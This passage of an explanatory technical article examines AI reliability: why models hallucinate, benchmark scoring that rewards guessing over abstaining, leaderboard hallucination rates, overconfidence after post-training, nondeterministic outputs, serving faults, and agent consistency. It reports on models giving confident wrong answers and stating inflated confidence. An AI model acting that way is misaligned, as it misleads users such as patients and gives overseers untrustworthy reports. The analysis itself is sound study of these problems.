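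The theorem does not explain arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. It also does not explain invented references, because real papers usually appear in many places, such as other papers' bibliographies and their authors' web pages, so few of them are facts seen only once. Invented references must have another cause, possibly that the model has too little capacity to store so many titles. The theorem does not cover summaries of a document the model has been given either, since software could check the summary against the source. The clinical notes that described examinations nobody had performed therefore need a different explanation.

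The theorem also does not apply to models that are not calibrated in this sense. A model that only repeats sentences from its training data never hallucinates, and neither does one that answers every question with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues gave the more useful example of a program that answers questions from a database or with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to all others. They concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for base models (those produced by pretraining) that predict text well.

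The word "fact" is also a problem because, as *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out, the original framework has no notion of truth apart from the text. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the source of the training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. The theorem is therefore partly about novelty, which users sometimes want.

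### Writing is harder than checking

The 2025 paper also covers errors that don't involve rare facts. It compares writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Suppose half the statements in a test are valid and half are errors. The valid statements are drawn according to how often they occur in real text, and the errors are drawn uniformly from all $|E|$ plausible errors. A language model can be turned into a checker that accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise.

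If the checker accepts a tenth of the errors, each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text, a calibrated model must also devote about a tenth of its own output to statements below the threshold. When there are far fewer valid statements than errors, valid ones can fill little of that tenth, so most of it consists of errors. Each half of the test contributes only half of the checker's overall error rate, which is why a 2 appears in the result:

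$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in checking} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time and the last two terms are small, the model will make errors at least about 20% of the time. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows learnable patterns and is easy to check, but it is impossible to check the birthday of someone the model has never read about.

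### When guessing pays

Post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model to be more helpful and accurate, could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests of AI models discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better than "I don't know".

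Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 300, while the other guesses and gets 30 of them right and 270 wrong. The model that guesses ranks higher on a leaderboard, with a score of 730 against 700. Of ten popular tests that the paper examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that includes a made-up claim.

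Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average value of answering is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 3 = 4p - 3,$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. The honest model still scores 700, but the guesser now scores 730 − 810 = −80.

For any other threshold $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula yields 3. Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

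Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. A model that follows the threshold correctly would answer with 80% confidence when the threshold is 75% and abstain when it is 90%. Testers could check this by comparing accuracy and errors at several thresholds, without having the model report its confidence. They also wanted the change made to the main tests that developers compete on, since a model that does well on a separate hallucination test can still rank lower on the main ones.

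This is a convincing account of an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Developers choose what to reward in training and don't have to copy the scoring of public tests. Leading models face the same tests but guess at noticeably different rates, so test scoring alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

The right penalty is also hard to choose, because a wrong film title is a nuisance while a wrong dose could kill someone. The paper acknowledges that matching penalties to real harms would be impractical in general tests, and that its three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how bad an error is. Its framework also doesn't cover the ambiguous requests discussed earlier, where the user meant the question in another way. Searching the web fills many gaps, but when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards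 a guess.

### How often current models guess

Since late 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has run a test that penalises wrong answers. At launch, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so answering raised the expected score only when a model was more than 50% confident. By October 2026 the test was one of nine in the firm's main index, which goes some way towards what Kalai and colleagues had proposed.

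Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which its page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

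These models ran at different effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" and the two Gemini models at "high". The setting can make a large difference. Among the questions it failed to get right, Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% at high effort but only 4% at medium. It is therefore safer to read each figure as describing a model at one setting.

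A model can have a low rate without being accurate, because one that refuses every question has a rate of zero. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The most accurate model at the time was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% of answers correct.

The table shows results per 100 questions on the current version. The last column uses a penalty of 3 instead of the firm's 1. The figures for Opus 5.5's right answers, for all wrong answers and for the last column are approximate calculations from the firm's published numbers.

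| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, failed to answer 21 questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 12 of them (57%). Because it missed so few questions, it still gave fewer wrong answers in total than Opus 5.5. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores well above both Gemini models, but with a penalty of 3 the three are about level. Someone answering quiz questions would prefer Fable, while a patient asking about a dose might do better using Argon and calling a pharmacist. The models might have abstained more if they had faced the higher penalty.

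"Guessing rate" is only an approximate name for this measure, because some wrong answers come from false statements that the model learned with high confidence, and a lucky guess counts as a right answer. The measure also covers only short factual questions, so it doesn't show how often a model would invent something in a long biography or a care plan.

Rates can fall a long way without a loss of accuracy, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol (92%) and GPT-6 Astra (51%) on the older version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But progress isn't steady. On the current version, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, nine points above GPT-6 Astra's. Changes to the test can also look like progress. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model's rate as 15%, and the later figure of 4% came from a revised set of questions.

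### Can the model's confidence be trusted?

A user could cope with guesses if each came with a reliable probability of being right. The best-known evidence on how training affects these probabilities is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, they matched less well.

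Simple arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain description need a doctor and 40% don't, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "needs a doctor". Pretraining penalises the model by the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually came next:

$$-0.6\log_2 q - 0.4\log_2(1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when $q$ is 0.6. At $q$ = 0.99 it rises to 2.67 bits, so overconfidence is expensive. But if training instead gives one point for each correct answer, the average reward is

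$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. A model that always gives the likelier answer earns the most, and its internal probability then no longer reveals that the answer is wrong 40% of the time. Real post-training mixes several kinds of reward, so the effect needn't be this extreme.

The puzzle experiment described earlier fits this pattern, although it didn't compare models before and after post-training. GPT-4.1's internal probabilities were far too high, while the confidence it stated when asked was about right on average but a poor guide to individual choices. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a simple baseline.

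Kalai and colleagues cited studies in which post-training reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cited Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that when models were trained further on facts that were new to them, hallucinations became less common at first but more common as training continued. Other research they cited found that a model's internal signals carry information about whether its answer is right, so a developer may be able to use them to detect some uncertainty that the answer doesn't express.

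A model can also express that doubt without percentages, by stating only what it has learned well. A model that doesn't know someone's exact birthday may still have good grounds for saying "sometime in autumn". Similarly, the health assistant could say that a reading of 91 is low for most people but can be normal with chronic lung disease, and ask whether the patient has it.

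## Why can the same input produce different answers?

A patient might ask the health assistant the same question twice, with the same wording and oximeter reading, and get "see a doctor today" the first time and "measure again tomorrow" the second. Three things can cause this. The developers may have set the software to choose its words partly at random. The model's arithmetic may give slightly different results depending on how many other people are using the server. Or the software that runs the model may have a fault that affects only some requests.

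The patient can't tell these causes apart, but they need different fixes. A developer can reduce random choice by changing one setting. Making the arithmetic consistent means rewriting low-level code, and fixing a fault requires engineers to find it first.

### Random choice

A language model gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

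$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens.

Suppose the assistant has only two options, with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. If it picks the first with probability $p$, two runs give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$.

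| Temperature | Probability of the first option | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes little difference here. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

A typical answer contains hundreds of tokens, so small chances of divergence add up. If two runs had a 1% chance of diverging at each token, they would still be identical after 200 tokens only 13% of the time. Once they diverge, each run continues from its own words, so the answers can grow further apart. Often, though, only the phrasing differs.

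Most systems don't sample from the full list of tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a September 2025 account of faults in its Claude models, explains that Claude considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Most of a model's vocabulary makes no sense at any given point in a sentence. Without this limit, if the senseless tokens had a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token answer would contain five on average.

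Developers have good reasons to want some variety. Someone who asks for another name for a shop doesn't want the same one again, and a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating the same text. Variety also helps when software can check the results. If each attempt at a program has a 30% chance of passing its tests, and the attempts are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five passes. Reinforcement learning needs variety because it rewards the better attempts at a task over the worse ones.

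These reasons hardly apply when a patient asks whether to see a doctor. If the probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 are well calibrated, always giving the more likely advice is right 62% of the time, while choosing between the two answers in proportion to their probabilities is right only 53% of the time.

### Arithmetic that depends on other users

At a temperature of zero, identical requests should produce identical answers. They often don't, and the reason starts with how computers add.

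Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 is rounded from 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is rounded to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but a model does an enormous number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

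Graphics chips do many calculations at once, but answering a request doesn't normally involve adding up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines found that finishing order, a popular explanation for why the order of additions changes, wasn't the main cause. When its researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

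The main cause is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so fast software splits each sum between several cores and combines the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would repeat its results exactly if everyone sent the same requests again at the same moments, but no user controls what the others send.

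Such tiny differences usually matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But once one token changes, everything after it can change too.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

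Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. A near-tie between two doses of a medicine would be more worrying.

The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the software can cut a long sum into pieces of a fixed length instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With this change, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. A company might reasonably accept the slowdown for a medical device but not for a general chatbot.

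In later tests for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, but their agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Rounding can't explain all of this variation, because reasoning models don't let users set the temperature and so ran at their default settings. Some tasks also involved browsing web pages, which can change between runs.

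### Faults in the serving software

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made its answers worse for some users, although the models themselves had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers accidentally increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

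The second began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third was in the step that selects the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens. The compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, had a bug that sometimes made this method return completely wrong tokens.

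Anthropic had a related problem in December 2024, when the most likely token occasionally disappeared from the list of candidates at a temperature of zero. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they sometimes ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed the compiler bug it had been masking. That bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and its appearance could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

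Users' experiences differed widely, partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 16% of requests went to a wrong server all day. If the system chose a server separately for each message, someone who sent ten messages would have an 83% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and most people would notice an occasional lapse. If every conversation stayed on its first server, 16% of people would get ten bad answers and everyone else would get none. Real routing was somewhere in between. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

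Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. The second fault didn't affect either platform.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting. According to Anthropic, this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the company relied too heavily on noisy tests.

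Noise could easily hide the first fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and the fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of the otherwise correct answers to them wrong. The score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. But on 1,000 fresh questions the score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This is compatible with the findings about batch size. Rounding may differ when a server is busy and so change the answer, but there is no reason to expect the changed answer to be worse on average.

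A similar episode followed in spring 2026, although this time the causes were in the Claude Code product and not in the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
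- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep responses short. A wider set of tests later linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it four days after adding it.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problem at first, partly because a separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the March bug in most of their sessions.

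Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that the company similarly moved all internal use to its customers' setup while investigating complaints about its own coding agent. Using the same setup as customers seems a sensible precaution, since a fault that depends on the exact configuration may never appear in a slightly different one.

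### Measuring consistency

The simplest way to measure consistency is to run the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent has to handle bookings, cancellations and refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

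If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

The Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, these scores mean that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. The team's earlier range of scores, 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, came from a faulty formula that scored a task as zero unless all its runs had the same outcome.

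The agents' methods varied as well as their results. They tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix of actions and between 0.58 and 0.78 for the sequence. The varying order may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

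Users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. To test how rewording affects agents, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments common in ordinary typing. One reworded question about the population of a capital city ended with "latest census pls". The researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1.

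These scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent that solved 80% of the original tasks would solve about 61% of the reworded ones. The ratio probably understates how much wording matters, because an agent that failed ten tasks it had previously solved, but solved ten it had previously failed, would still score 1.

Most agents coped better with failing tools than with casually typed requests. When the researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, nine of the 15 agents scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the equivalent measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that rewording does the most damage on open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different web search, whereas customer service tasks allow only a few valid actions.

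More capable models are not always more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a problem. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

However, the consistency score partly depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time could score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds only 16.7% of the time can't score below 0.44, because most of its runs fail and so have the same outcome. The least accurate agent on Princeton's list has that success rate and a consistency score of 0.80, higher than the scores of ten other agents.

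### Steady errors and varying errors

Another approach is to ask how much of a system's error is the same every time. Let $\bar y$ be the share of runs in which the system answers a question correctly. Its error rate on that question splits into two parts:

$$1 - \bar y = \underbrace{(1-\bar y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the steady part, the distance between the system's average result and the right one. Variance is the part that changes between runs. Suppose two health assistants each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, and each is right 80% of the time:

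| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Always right about 80 patients, always wrong about 20 | Right in four runs out of five for every patient |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over five runs | 80% | 94% |

Voting helps assistant B a good deal, provided its runs are independent, but does nothing for assistant A.

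*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of split to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples that came before the question, so the variance on those two tests includes sensitivity to context as well as random choice.

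They found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in runs with above-median reasoning than in shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This doesn't mean that reasoning causes inconsistency. Raising the models' reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the varying share for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons at length on a question it usually answers quickly, something may already have gone wrong.

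On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even when a system becomes more accurate and more consistent. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, variance's share of error rises from 50% to 67%.

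Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this prediction is limited because separating steady errors from varying ones requires a known right answer, which many important tasks don't have, and because the models tested are now well behind the best available. The researchers also acknowledged that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, steady errors could come to dominate as models improve.

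Averaging several answers reduces the part of the error that varies between them. In one experiment, researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same, as it does when oximeter readings are averaged. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

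### Repeatable but wrong

Making a system consistent is easy, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are correct. An assistant that tells everyone to rest at home will never contradict itself, but it will be wrong about every patient who needs a doctor. Similarly, setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order of addition guarantees the same answer to the same request, but if that answer contains a wrong dose, every patient who sends the request will get it.

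Repeatability can make an error more convincing. A patient who asks twice and gets the same advice may take the second answer as confirmation, even though the software has only repeated the same calculation. Letting the answers vary would reveal some of the model's uncertainty, which is why researchers use repeated sampling to detect it.

Repeatability is still useful for debugging. Engineers can rerun a request that gave a wrong answer, change one thing at a time and see when the error goes away. Anthropic's compiler bug was hard to diagnose because the same request could work once and fail the next time.

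## How does uncertainty pass from one stage to the next?

The output of each step in a pipeline becomes the input to the next, so an error in one step usually carries into later ones. Those steps can shrink the error, enlarge it or turn it into a statement that no longer looks doubtful. Engineers can calculate the effect in advance for a simple instrument, but for an agent that takes 50 steps, they have to run the agent many times and measure what happens.

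### The rule for small errors

An oximeter calculates oxygen from a ratio, $R$, of its red and infrared light signals. A common textbook approximation is

$$\text{oxygen (\%)} = 110 - 25R$$

A ratio of 0.68 therefore gives a reading of 93%. The light signals are noisy, so suppose the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard rule for passing a small error through a function $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) \approx \big(f'(x)\big)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

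where $f'(x)$ is the slope, the change in the output per unit of change in the input. The slope here is −25 and the variance of the ratio is 0.0064, so the variance of the reading is 625 × 0.0064 = 4. Its standard deviation is 2 percentage points.

The rule is exact for this formula because the formula's graph is a straight line. For a curve, it works only when the error is small. Suppose the assistant estimates the area of a round wound from its width. At a width of 10 mm, the area is about 79 mm², and the rule gives a change of 16 mm² for a 1 mm error in the width, which is roughly correct. For a 5 mm error, the rule gives a change of 79 mm² in either direction, but the area actually rises by 98 mm² when the width is 5 mm larger and falls by 59 mm² when it is 5 mm smaller.

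Wu, Yuan and Ma, in *Visualizing Flow of Uncertainty through Analytical Processes* (2012), avoided this limit with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws many plausible inputs, runs each one through the pipeline and measures how widely the outputs spread. This takes more computing than the slope rule but also works for large errors.

Wu and colleagues also showed that uncertainty can split when analysts divide data and merge when they combine findings. In their example, an analyst studying customer complaints could conclude that women complained more and men complained less. Leaving out one highly uncertain correlation narrowed the conclusion to women complaining more, but made it more reliable.

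When a stage combines two values, the uncertainty of the result depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose the assistant subtracts yesterday's oxygen reading from today's, and each has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 8, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8. But if three-quarters of each reading's variance comes from an error that the device repeats on both days, that error cancels, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.4. If the assistant averages the two readings instead, the shared error raises the standard deviation of the average from 1.4 to 1.9.

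### How a threshold turns noise into erratic advice

Suppose the assistant raises an alarm whenever a reading is below 92. The slope rule doesn't work for this step, because the output changes only when the reading crosses 92, where it switches between alarm and no alarm.

The calculation instead requires the probability that a reading crosses the threshold. If the patient's true level is 93 and rounding is ignored, her readings can be modeled as a normal distribution (bell curve) around 93, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the true level, so about 31% of readings fall below it. The chance that two readings lead to different advice is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%.

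A 2-point fluctuation that would barely matter on a chart has produced two contradictory outputs, "raise the alarm" and "all is well", although the patient's condition hasn't changed.

Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation to 1 point. The alarm then goes off 16% of the time, and two such averages disagree 27% of the time. How much averaging helps depends on how close the patient is to the threshold:

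| True oxygen level | Alarm, single reading | Two readings disagree | Alarm, average of four | Two averages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 93 | 31% | 43% | 16% | 27% |
| 94 | 16% | 27% | 2% | 4% |
| 96 | 2% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At exactly 92, averaging doesn't help, because the average is as likely to fall on one side as the other. The last row is probably too optimistic for a real device. A clip that slips can produce readings far lower than a normal distribution allows for, and four readings from the same cold finger aren't independent.

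Engineers can also make the alarm harder to switch off than to switch on. If it starts when a reading is below 92 but stops only when one is above 95, the patient with a true level of 93 sees the advice change after about 21% of readings instead of 43%. The steadier advice is less accurate, because the alarm is on 66% of the time instead of 31%, even though her true level stays above 92.

A system can instead pass on the reading and its likely error along with the alarm, so that later steps can distinguish a reading of 91.9 from one of 80.

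### Why step confidence doesn't multiply

An agent's chance of correctly finishing a task with many steps can differ from the product of its chances of getting each step right. Lin and colleagues showed why with a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at every step. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the agent states 50% confidence in each. Multiplying gives 25%, which is correct if a separate coin toss decides each step. But if one toss decides both steps, the chance that the whole task succeeds is 50% when both succeed on heads, and zero when the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

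For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is a single number, the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so each $s_i^2$ equals $p_i(1-p_i)$. When $\rho$ is zero, the second term vanishes and multiplying $p_1$ by $p_2$ is correct. $\rho$ is positive when the steps tend to fail together, as they might if a noisy recording causes errors in both the list of symptoms and the list of medicines.

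If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 80% to 90% of runs. Multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the steps fail independently, gives 81%, so the error is at most 9 percentage points. Over 20 such steps, multiplying gives 12%, but the true figure is 90% if the same runs fail at every step.

Some probabilities do multiply correctly. If $q_t$ is the chance that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded, the chance that all $T$ steps succeed is exactly

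$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

however the steps influence one another. If $q_t$ is always 0.95, about 36% of runs get through 20 steps without an error and 8% get through 50. This makes the late values of $q_t$ hard to measure. Of 1,000 test runs, fewer than 100 would still be free of errors by the last step.

Multiplying probabilities across steps also magnifies overconfidence. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but is right only 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points per step. If the steps are independent, the agent's stated confidences imply an 81% chance that all four are right, but the true chance is 41%, a gap of 40 points.

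Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they had a model answer chains of four maths or trivia questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16 to 20 points on single questions. For whole chains, it was 36 to 53 points when they multiplied the model's stated confidence in each answer. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence inflated the estimate by about 47 points, and the correlation had about a tenth of that effect.

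### Confidence during a long run

Asking an agent whether it will finish the task avoids the multiplication. Lin and colleagues tested this on four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for answers to 300 questions that required facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B carried out tasks in a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

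The researchers compared these statements with a baseline that used only the current step number. They fitted the baseline to the outcomes of other runs, so it amounted to a rule such as "runs still going at step 40 usually fail".

In the household tasks, this crude rule separated successful runs from failed ones far better than the models' stated probabilities did. Given one moment from a successful run and one from a failed run, it ranked the successful run higher about three-quarters of the time for both models. Qwen's stated probabilities did so only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Llama's did so 29% of the time, which means they tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

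The step number was informative because successful runs finished early. The agent completed 97% of the easiest type of household task, which took 16 steps on average, and 14% of the hardest type, which took 46.

The short question-answering runs gave a different result. Most took about three steps, so the step number carried little information. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the baseline did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were too small to establish which was better. Whether an agent's confidence adds anything useful seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a developer would have to check it for each product.

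A single overall score can hide the worst errors. The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. A positive figure means overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions, up to 6 steps | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions, up to 6 steps | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household, up to 50 steps | −11.7 | +42.0 |
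| Llama-3.1-8B | Household, up to 50 steps | +30.1 | +83.2 |

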